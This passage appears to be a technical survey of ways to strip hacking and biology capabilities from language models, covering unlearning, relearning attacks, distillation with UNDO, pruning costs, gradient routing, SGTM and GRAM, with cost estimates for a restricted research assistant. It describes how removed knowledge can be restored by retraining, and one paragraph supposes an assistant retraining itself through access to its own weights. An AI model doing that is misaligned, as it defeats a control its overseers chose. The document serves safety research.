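The lab has to find settings that remove the capability without ruining the model, and these settings vary widely. Li and colleagues tried layers from the third to the last, 10 to 1,000 training batches, and retain weights from 1 to 10,000. They settled on a retain weight of 5,000 for one open model, Zephyr-7B, and 7 for another, Yi-34B. Dang and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters partly because the forget loss fails to converge where activations are larger than c, as happens in middle and late layers. Their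 variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the size of the activations without extra computation.

Settings also differ between capability profiles. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), the RMU retain weight was eight times the forget weight for one forget set and four times for another. A small error in a setting can badly damage skills the model is meant to keep. When Lee and colleagues used MaxEnt to remove multiplication and division from a small model, a learning rate of 0.0001 left it 81% accurate at addition and subtraction. Accuracy fell to 48% when the rate was doubled and to 4.5% when it was tripled.

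Trying every combination of 30 layers, five training lengths and five retain weights would take 750 runs, or about $1,000 for the $20 million model at $1.33 a run. Testing takes longer than unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried to restore the lost knowledge with seven kinds of further training, and one attempt took about 8 minutes, including the tests along the way. At that rate, seven attempts on one model take nearly an hour, while the unlearning run should take about a minute by the FLOP formula. Lee and colleagues tested 12 models for each method and domain, using three settings with four random seeds each. Seven attempts on each model would take about 11 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,100 if scaled up to 100 billion parameters at $2 an hour.

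Preparing the data can take more work than the search. Lee and colleagues had trouble with the forget and retain texts published with WMDP, especially in biology. They suspect that the two collections differed so much in style that a model could tell them apart that way and so learned little about the subject. They had another AI model rewrite both as questions and answers, then experimented with mixtures. A lab would have to repeat some of this work for every capability it wants to remove.

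Unlearning also produces a separate set of weights for each profile. A copy of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing it is cheap, but the lab can't serve the variant from the flagship's chips unless those chips have enough memory for both models.

### Damage to neighbouring skills

Li and colleagues measured the damage from an early version of their method, CUT, which steered the model's activations away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. They removed biological and hacking knowledge together. The scores below are percentages on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives 25%.

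| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (WMDP-Cyber) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| Introductory computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |

The general score doesn't show the losses that matter most to an alignment researcher. Yi-34B lost only about 4 points on general knowledge but 15 in computer science and 38 in computer security, so it would be poorly suited to checking whether a test sandbox is secure. Such damage can easily cost more than the unlearning. If it lowered the compute ratio of the $20 million model only slightly, to 0.99, the loss would be worth $200,000.

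A lab can try to repair the copy by training it on the skills it should have kept, but this can undo the unlearning. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on biology and computing but used general Wikipedia text instead, because retain text too close to the forget set taught the model the removed material again. When they fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text, its hacking score recovered. A lab may therefore need several rounds of unlearning, repair and testing, and the staff time probably costs more than the chips.

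### Evidence that the knowledge is suppressed

Early results suggested that unlearning removed knowledge from a model, but later work undermined this interpretation. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect answers in the activations of unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But as Kaleem (2026) recounts in *Compared to What?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered the rest. The recovered facts were not in the new training text, so the models must still have held them. Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning was often no more robust than ordinary safety training.

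Lee and colleagues tested whether a better unlearning objective could solve the problem. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. An unlearning method that works on outputs can't do better than this. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it, so its weights evidently still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs hadn't shown.

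Kaleem compared ways of detecting such hidden knowledge, using two small models that had learned the birth cities of fictional people. The tests also covered an oracle that had never learned the cities, and models with the facts deliberately left intact in their lower layers. After RMU, probes found no more trace of the cities than in the oracle. But training on half of the forgotten people improved the model's answers about the other half far more than the same kind of training did for the oracle. Probe results that show no trace of the knowledge, like those of Li and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that it has been removed.

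The unlearned models also gave the correct city a much lower probability than the oracle did. A model that was never trained on facts about a person has no basis for ranking the correct city unusually low, so a low ranking is a sign of unlearning. The check requires no access to the unlearned model beyond its output probabilities, but it does require a matched model that was never trained on the facts. For a frontier model, producing that matched model would take the second pretraining run the lab was trying to avoid.

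### Newer methods

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, attributed the weakness to unlearning methods changing the wrong parameters. They inserted personal details of invented people into known parameters of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then checked which parameters each method changed. Current methods largely missed the ones that held the details. When the researchers gave a simple method the location of the details, it erased them, and the erasure resisted attempts at recovery. Nobody knows where such details are stored in an ordinary model. The researchers knew only because they had controlled which parameters learned the details during further pretraining on a mixture of roughly 7.7 billion tokens. A lab that wants cheap and reliable deletion may therefore have to prepare for it while training its flagship model.

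Other new methods try to find the knowledge afterwards. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer separately for each forget text, at the point where the model's answer has settled. On a test with fictitious authors, its 8-billion-parameter model was much closer than RMU's to one that had never learned the facts. It also withstood reworded questions and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, though both are weaker attacks than retraining. The method's retain term compares the edited model with the original at every layer, so each step takes more computation than in RMU, but the total should still be tiny compared with pretraining.

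A third approach leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) add small networks that turn down selected activations when the input concerns the forgotten topic. These networks have about 0.01% as many parameters as the model, and training them took 14 GiB of memory, compared with 71 GiB for other methods. Prompts designed to extract the forgotten knowledge succeeded much less often than with the best competing method (a recall of 0.052 against 0.250). The original weights still contain the knowledge, and anyone who has them can leave out the added networks, so Prenkaj and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge is gone can only be true of the combined system.

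*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also avoids changing the weights. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the hacking score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the general knowledge score by less than one point. Each model requires a new search for the layer and strength of the intervention, with one evaluation per combination. Variants of this kind share the flagship's weights, so the lab could also avoid keeping a second full copy.

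### How much robustness a lab needs

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what the people with access to the model can do.

| Access | What a user can do | What the restriction must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant inside a lab | Write prompts and supply documents | Unusual or deliberately misleading prompts |
| Fine-tuning service | Also train the model through the developer's interface | Relearning from the training data that the service accepts |
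| Published or stolen weights | Change or retrain anything | Long retraining with well-chosen data |

Li and colleagues designed their method for models that stay on the developer's servers, and they acknowledge that anyone who downloads the weights can easily restore the removed knowledge. For published weights, there is better evidence for filtering the pretraining data. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering withstood retraining far longer than added safeguards such as circuit breaking. Lee and colleagues propose UNDO to make unlearning harder to reverse, but it adds a distillation stage that takes far more compute than the unlearning.

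An assistant inside a lab has much less to withstand, since its users normally can't retrain it. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would extract dangerous answers from Yi-34B. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU. This result is encouraging for a lab that wants the cheap method, although the test used only one biology question and one hacking question.

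The case against relying on suppression is that the knowledge remains in the model, and tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try. An assistant that works for days on code, logs and other models' outputs will process many inputs that no tester anticipated. Later training is a more definite danger. Kaleem cites work by Hu and colleagues (2024) in which training on small amounts of related data restored unlearned knowledge, and a lab would probably keep training its assistant on code. The lab can reduce this risk by doing the unlearning after all other training and repeating it after every update. At the search and test costs estimated above, each repetition would cost about $2,000 in computing, or $24,000 a year for monthly updates, plus staff time and any repairs.

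An alignment researcher's assistant may run training jobs as part of its work. If it can also access its own weights, it could retrain itself to restore the removed capabilities, even though its users can't. The lab would have to block that access or pay for a restriction that can survive retraining.

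## Distilling a restricted model from an unrestricted one

Unlearning is cheap, but it leaves the unwanted knowledge in the model's weights. A lab can discard those weights and keep the model's behaviour through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. To build a restricted variant, the lab applies unlearning to a copy of the flagship, uses that copy as the teacher, and trains the student from random weights.

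### Why the student lacks the hidden knowledge

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that actually comes next in a text. A student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. It minimises

KL(p_T, p_S) = Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) ÷ p_S(v))

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. On ordinary code, the teacher might give them 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, and the student learns which continuations are likely. On hacking text, a teacher that has undergone MaxEnt unlearning gives each token about 25%. The student processes the hacking text but learns nothing about which command comes next.

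Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating their oracle experiment with a randomly initialised student. This student relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only oracle it had copied, while the student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned it faster. The two students produced nearly the same outputs before relearning, so the difference came from their starting weights.

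A lab has no oracle, so the researchers then used unlearned models as teachers. The students were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. The students' robustness depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy at addition and subtraction and 6.8% at multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher's student was less robust. A teacher's outputs can evidently carry traces of a skill that it no longer displays. They can also pass on other unwanted traits, which also matters in post-training.

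### UNDO: starting from a damaged copy

In these experiments, a fresh student took as many training steps as the original model. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. Each weight becomes

θ = (1 − α) × θ_u + α × β × N

Here θ_u is the weight in the unlearned model, N is a random number of the kind used to initialise new models, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. If α is zero, the unlearned model is unchanged, and if both are 1, the student starts from random weights. In practice, cost and robustness depended mostly on α, while β made little difference.

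The researchers tried α from 0.1 to 0.8 on two small models. They aimed to remove Korean from the first, which had 100 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They aimed to remove multiplication and division from the second, which had 300 million parameters and was trained on arithmetic and English text. Distillation stopped once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The researchers then attacked each student with 500 steps of training on the forget set, at ten learning rates, and counted the most successful attempt.

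Lee and colleagues scored robustness as the share of the gap between unlearning and perfect filtering that UNDO closed. If the attack brought an unlearned model back to 80% accuracy, a filtered one to 40% and the UNDO model to 60%, the score would be 0.5. They report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

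The savings in compute and labels are both smaller than they look. The compute figure is based on training steps and leaves out the teacher, which also has to process every token. This adds about 2 FLOP per teacher parameter to the 6 per parameter for training the student, so each step takes a third more compute if the models are the same size. If the steps cover equal numbers of tokens, the range becomes 80% to 107%. For the $20 million model from the earlier examples, UNDO would cost $16 million to $21 million, while filtering and retraining would cost about $20.2 million. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also needed few labels, because a classifier did most of the sorting.

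The student also inherits any damage from the unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, and the student had to reach only 95% of that, or about 76%.

### Weaker results on a real model

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, using the biology and hacking questions in WMDP. They did not have Google's pretraining data and could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original 2 trillion. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt harder to reverse, but it lowered the general knowledge score (MMLU) by about 5 points on average. Other methods of hardening unlearning offered a similar balance between robustness and lost performance. More noise made the model unusable, since guessing gives 25%:

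| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The small models had recovered from an α of 0.6, but only after distillation on about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results to the short distillation and expect companies with more compute and the original data to do better. This is plausible, but distilling the $20 million model on 20% to 35% of its data would cost $5.3 million to $9.3 million, compared with about $4,000 for 0.015%.

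### The argument over price

When Lee and colleagues presented the work on the Alignment Forum in June 2025, one commenter found the results underwhelming because closing even half the robustness gap with a model trained on filtered data took around 30% of the compute for training from scratch. The commenter had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1% of that compute, and suggested adding noise only where it was needed. The *LACUNA* experiments later gave this idea some support, but only in models where the researchers already knew where the information was stored.

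The researchers replied that the percentages were best read as a comparison between noise levels, and that labs probably had faster ways to distil. They and the commenter were both surprised that full distillation had taken as much compute as training on filtered data. The commenter would have expected about a tenth. One possible reason is that the original models were undertrained, which would make distillation's compute use look high by comparison. Another is that the researchers never adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the teacher's probabilities favour the most likely tokens.

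The commenter also doubted that unlearning added much to a filter. An RMU model behaves roughly as if it recognised harmful text and produced noise there. A lab could instead train a small classifier, skip the tokens it flags and distil the unmodified flagship on the rest. The researchers objected that an unmodified teacher can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a filter removes every sentence that places a company's data centre in one city but keeps a sentence about its data centre in another. When predicting the city in the remaining sentence, a teacher that knows about both data centres will give both cities a high probability, and the student will learn both. In preliminary tests, filtering followed by distillation had failed on simple stories and worked better on languages. The commenter suspected that an RMU teacher would reveal unwanted knowledge in much the same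 places, but nobody had tested this.

If a lab wants several capability profiles, the choice between filtering and unlearning affects the budget. With filtering, the lab could run the flagship over the data once, store its predictions and skip different tokens for each student. Unlearning requires a separate teacher and a new pass over the data for each profile.

The researchers' best argument on price was that labs already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning the teacher first would add very little to the cost, perhaps the estimate given earlier of about $2,000 for a search and its tests. However, this applies only if the restricted student replaces the ordinary one, because a lab that wants to offer both has to distil twice. UNDO with light noise may still be useful as a trial. The commenter conceded that a lab could use 10% of the compute to check that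 the unlearning works before committing to a full distillation.

### What determines the cost of a student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is worth its cost. With the usual rule of thumb for FLOP, their cost formula becomes

C = 6 × S × D + 2 × T × D + 6 × T × D_T

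where S and T are the student's and teacher's parameters, D is the number of tokens in the distillation and D_T the number in the teacher's own pretraining. The three terms are the costs of training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A lab that already has a flagship can leave out the last one.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always matches distillation if the student has enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only when data or compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A flagship meets the second condition, so whether distilling from it is more efficient depends on the number of training tokens. They also found that a better teacher helps only up to a point, beyond which it is too hard for the student to imitate and the student gets worse, a pattern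 known as the capacity gap. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a smaller teacher with the same loss would work equally well and cost less to run.

### A student a tenth of the teacher's size

For example, the flagship, which has 100 billion active parameters and cost $20 million to train on 15 trillion tokens, could be the teacher for a student with 10 billion. Training the student on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the teacher over those tokens would take another 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 43% of the flagship's training compute, and the teacher accounts for more than three quarters of that total.

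| Variant | Tokens | Training the variant | Running the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of equal size | 15 trillion | $20 million | $6.7 million | $26.7 million |
| Student a tenth the size | 15 trillion | $2 million | $6.7 million | $8.7 million |
| Student a tenth the size | 1.5 trillion | $0.2 million | $0.67 million | $0.87 million |
| Small model pretrained on filtered data | 15 trillion | $2 million | none | $2.2 million, with the filter |

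These figures assume that running the teacher uses the chips as fully as training does. This is reasonable because the teacher only processes existing text. Generating new text for the student would be slower and more expensive. None of the rows include the cost of post-training.

Distilling the small model costs four times as much as pretraining it on the same amount of filtered text. Distillation is cheaper only if the student needs fewer than about 3.7 trillion tokens, a quarter of the flagship's data. The UNDO experiments give little reason to expect a student trained from scratch to need so few, but companies that shrink their own models have needed far fewer.

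### Pruned model families

These companies start by pruning a large model, or cutting out its least useful parts, and then repair the smaller model by distillation from the original. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe doing this at the chip maker NVIDIA in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and then to 4 billion parameters, and called the results Minitron. Distilling each one took 94 billion tokens, about one-fortieth of the 3.8 trillion used to train NVIDIA's previous 8-billion-parameter model.

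The researchers put the compute saving for the whole family at only 1.8 times, because training the largest model takes most of the compute. For a lab that already has its flagship, the relevant figure is the saving on each extra model, which is less than fortyfold. Their calculation leaves out the teacher's inference. Including it, at a third of the compute of a training step for the large model, reduces the saving to about 25 times for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18 times for the smaller one. They also tried 33 candidate designs on 1.8 billion tokens each, which added 59 billion tokens to the 188 billion used for the two final models.

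Developers can also compress other companies' models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes 4-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 94 billion tokens. *UniComp* (2026) includes another 100 billion tokens for adapting the teacher model first, and estimates that the whole process takes 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $28,000 to $92,000.

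A newer method produces several sizes in one run. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens so that versions with 9 billion and 6 billion parameters could be cut from it without further training. The paper estimates that separate compression would have taken 750 billion tokens, including 480 billion for exploratory runs, and that pretraining the two smaller models would have taken 40 trillion. Its reported 360-fold reduction compares token counts with pretraining the smaller models and excludes the large model's pretraining. The reduction in FLOP is closer to 200-fold when the teacher model's computation during the run is included. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a 30-billion-parameter model and obtained two smaller versions using 160 billion tokens.

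A restricted variant may not get these savings, because they depend on keeping the teacher's weights. Muralidharan and colleagues found that early in distillation, after 1.8 billion tokens, a pruned student's loss against the teacher had fallen to 0.37, while a randomly initialised student's was still 2.34. But a pruned student of an unlearned teacher also keeps some of the weights that may still hold the unwanted knowledge, much like an UNDO student with little noise. The NVIDIA papers describe ways to make models smaller and report no tests for hidden capabilities. In the elastic models, every version is part of the same set of weights, and extracting a smaller version reduces the model's size without targeting any particular skill. A lab that wants to use pruning would have to run its own relearning tests, and might have to add noise and pay for a longer distillation.

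### What a smaller student gives up

The loss of ability is uneven. The three models that Taghibakhshi and colleagues obtained from one run scored as follows, in percent.

| Test | 12 billion | 9 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.0 | 66.8 | 61.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 63.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
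| Average of six tests | 77.4 | 76.0 | 70.6 |

Cutting the model's size by a quarter lowered its scores only slightly, but halving it lowered them by 7 points in programming and more than 9 in science. In the Minitron family, the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 35.4% for the 15-billion-parameter model to 31.6% for the larger student and 23.3% for the smaller. All of these students were more than a tenth the size of their teachers, so the student in the example would probably lose more. That loss would be a serious drawback for an assistant that has to write research code and design experiments, and it would add to any damage from the unlearning.

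A larger student is a fairly cheap remedy, because the cost of running the teacher stays the same. With 1.5 trillion tokens, a student half the flagship's size would cost about $1.7 million. This is roughly twice the cost of a student one-tenth the flagship's size, but the larger student would have five times as many parameters.

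## Getting several capability profiles from one training run

A distilled student needs its own training run, and an unlearned teacher has to process the data again for every new capability profile. A lab that plans for its restricted variant before it pretrains the flagship can avoid much of this expense. It can leave the sensitive material out of the main run and train a copy of the model on it afterwards, or include the material from the start and control which parameters it updates.

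### Adding capabilities to a filtered base

In the approach mentioned earlier, which researchers call branching, a lab trains the restricted model first and then trains copies of it further, each on one sensitive domain. Unlearning and distillation start with the full model instead. Branching leaves no sensitive material hidden in the restricted model, because the model never learned it, but the flagship has to learn that material late in training and in a short time.

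The lab can train every parameter of each copy, which produces a complete new model per domain. Or it can freeze the base and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which changes a weight matrix W to

W + B × A

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has d rows and m columns, B has r columns and A has r rows, so the adapter has r × (d + m) numbers, compared with d × m in W. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained, the adapted matrices have 1,600 × 6,400 entries and r is about 128. Each adapter therefore has about 1 million numbers for a matrix of 10 million. Over the whole model, one domain's adapter comes to 49 million parameters, or 6% of the total.

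A copy trained only on virology would get worse at other things, so Roland and colleagues mixed in general text. For each batch of sensitive text, they used one batch of general text with adapters and four with full copies. Cybersecurity made up 0.25% of their data. At the same proportions, adding cybersecurity back to the $20 million model from the earlier examples would cost about $100,000 with an adapter or $250,000 with a full copy.

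These estimates are probably too low for a frontier lab, which would use more hacking material and add reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Roland and colleagues also warn that adapters may be too small to absorb as much as a model learns in pretraining. Their test used little sensitive data and trained on it only once, conditions that favour adapters.

### Gradient routing

The alternative is to train a model on everything at once and keep the sensitive knowledge in one part of it. After the model predicts a token, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the prediction. *Gradient routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed cancelling some of these changes according to the subject of the text. The developer adds spare components to the model, directs what the model learns from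 sensitive text into those components during training, and deletes them at the end.

Suppose a model has one general weight and one spare weight, and training on a sentence about software exploits would normally raise the first by 0.03 and the second by 0.04. Gradient routing makes only the second change. When the lab later sets the spare weight to zero, it removes whatever the model learned from that sentence.

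In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradient routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the first version had hurt a small language model's performance a lot, and expected better results from masking individual parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The original method blocked gradients at the model's activations, which also distorted the gradients for earlier parameters because training programs calculate gradients backwards through the layers. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the general parameters.

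Shilov and colleagues tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token on its own. The training rules were as follows.

| Text | Reserved parameters | General parameters |
|---|---|---|
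| Labelled as biology | Active, learning | Active, frozen |
| Labelled as general | Switched off | Active, learning |
| Unlabelled | Active, learning | Active, learning |

Switching off the reserved parameters on some general text trains the rest of the model to work without them. Only a tenth of the non-biology text had a label, and the unlabeled text went through ordinary training.

With the reserved parameters deleted, the model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute, although the paper also gives the penalty as 6% in two places. For the $20 million model, 5% would be $1 million. The penalty may vary a good deal. In a smaller test with English and Spanish children's stories, the SGTM model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training. The 5% is also measured against an ordinary model, and in the Wikipedia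 test filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because the compute saved on biology went to other subjects.

The biology knowledge removed by SGTM was hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. A model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model trained without only the biology articles took 325 steps.

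A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were no better than SGTM at general knowledge. SGTM still took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles. But its biology improved faster at first, so SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

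### The unrestricted version can suffer more

A lab that wants two models also needs the version that keeps the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues hoped SGTM would make this version better than one fine-tuned on the sensitive material later, because earlier research suggests that models learn some material better when it is present throughout pretraining. With the standard settings, this version was poor at biology, no better than an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The few reserved units had to learn the subject almost alone. These settings would not work for a lab that needs its flagship model to have expert knowledge of virology.

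The researchers then reserved four times as many units and let biology text update some of the shared parameters. The biology penalty before deletion fell from 85% to 30%, and general knowledge was slightly better than the ordinary model's. In biology, this flagship would still have lost the equivalent of nearly a third of its training. Removal was also slightly weaker after the change, leaving the model as good at biology as an ordinary one trained with 12% of the compute, compared with 5% for the filtered model.

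### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues tackled both problems with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which they published in July 2026. They worked at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic. Each layer of a language model has a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small MLP beside it for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is

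h_out = Σ m_i × E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core and E₂ onwards are the modules. Each m_i is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1.

The flagship has all four switches set to 1, and the research assistant has the cybersecurity switch, m₃, set to 0. If the core contributes 2.0 to one number in the output, the cybersecurity module −0.5 and the other three modules a total of 0.4, that number is 1.9 in the flagship and 2.4 in the assistant. The lab can also delete the cybersecurity module from the assistant's copy of the weights, so that someone who steals that copy can't switch the module back on.

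Many large models contain groups of small networks called experts and learn which ones to use for each token. GRAM uses the label on the data to select the active module during training, instead of learning which one to use. After training, the lab chooses which modules are active.

Training uses two kinds of batch:

- On general text, the core is active and learns. With a set probability, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns, which accustoms the core to working with modules on or off.
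- On text from a sensitive domain, the core and that domain's module are active. The module always learns, while the core and the model's other shared parameters learn only with a second set probability.

In the 800-million-parameter model, these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.5. Every cybersecurity batch updated the cybersecurity module, and about half also updated the core. The main difference from SGTM's standard settings is that the core learns from some sensitive text, which lets the lab accept less clean removal in exchange for a better flagship.

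The trade-off was clear in a small model trained on children's stories. Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios, the share of its training an ordinary model needed to perform equally well. When the core never learned from sensitive batches, the ratio was 0.90 on general text, 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed topics. When the core always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, so the model also improved on the topics it was supposed to lack.

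The probability of activating a random module on general text affects which of the lab's models loses quality. At zero, the core scored 0.98 on general text with all modules deleted but only 0.87 with one active, so the less restricted versions lost quality. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both configurations scored about 0.93. At 1, the core depended on the modules, and its score without them dropped to 0.79.

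GRAM also needs changes to the training code. Large runs usually split a batch into pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. If the pieces have different labels, gradients from general text can get into a sensitive module's total and dilute what it learns. The researchers wrote code to freeze the right modules for each piece, which raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 in a test on a 200-million-parameter model. They expect using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers might prefer to avoid. This work would be a one-off cost, but nobody has estimated it.

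### Tests on stories and dual-use data

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million synthetic children's stories. Four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters, had modules. For comparison, they also trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. GRAM's average ratio was 0.94 on general stories (0.96 for filtering), 0.95 on retained topics (0.96 for filtering) and 0.77 on removed topics (0.78 for filtering).

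The last two numbers are high because most of what helps a model predict a children's story is the same for any topic. The difference is easier to see in the stories the model writes. Given a prompt about a boy woken before dawn by a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was deleted. When the number of topics with modules increased from four to 20, the general score stayed at about 0.88, but removal became somewhat weaker.

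The 800-million-parameter experiment was more realistic. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive domains, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues report these average ratios over five profiles, one with no sensitive domain and four with one sensitive domain each.

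| Method | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed, after elicitation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM and LoRA removed capabilities nearly as well as filtering, and a little further training on the forget set restored much less of what was removed than it did after MaxEnt. The differences on general text are within the margins of error. GRAM's higher score on retained domains is harder to interpret. The researchers think training on all four domains helped with each one, but GRAM's training also sampled sensitive text at three or four times the rate of that text's share of the data.

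The averages hide large differences between domains. When only virology was retained, GRAM's ratio fell to 0.07 on Lisp and 0.65 on nuclear physics, but only to 0.76 on cybersecurity. This is discouraging for a lab that wants an assistant without hacking skill, because a model with no cybersecurity module still predicted security papers as well as an ordinary model did three quarters of the way through training. Better routing would not help much, since LoRA's base had never trained on the cybersecurity set and still scored 0.72 with its virology adapter attached. The set consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and much of their content overlaps with general computing. It is unknown how the deletion would affect a model's ability to break into a system.

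### Do the results hold for larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At each size, they compared GRAM and LoRA with a model trained only on general text and virology. The table shows three of the sizes.

| Parameters | General text: filtering | General text: GRAM | Removed domains: filtering | Removed domains: GRAM | After elicitation: filtering | After elicitation: GRAM |
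|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and removal improved with size under both methods. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, even though the ratio fell as they dropped further behind unrestricted models of the same size. This matters for safety because an attacker cares about what the model can do, not how it compares with an unrestricted one.

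The fixed size of the test also partly explains the improvement after elicitation. The test used about half a million tokens per domain at every model size, while the training data grew with the models. Those tokens were equivalent to 1.3% of a domain's training text at 800 million parameters and about 0.2% at 5 billion.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. The researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion, so there are no error margins. The largest GRAM model also scored 1.51 on virology, as if it had trained about 1.5 times as long as the ordinary model. The researchers trace this to the code that keeps gradients separate. In this experiment, only the largest GRAM model used that code. The smaller ones got extra sensitive text to make up for not having it, but the largest got the extra text too. The researchers believe the correct score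 would be close to those of filtering and LoRA, but they did not repeat the run. Even this model used only about one three-thousandth of the compute of the $20 million model.

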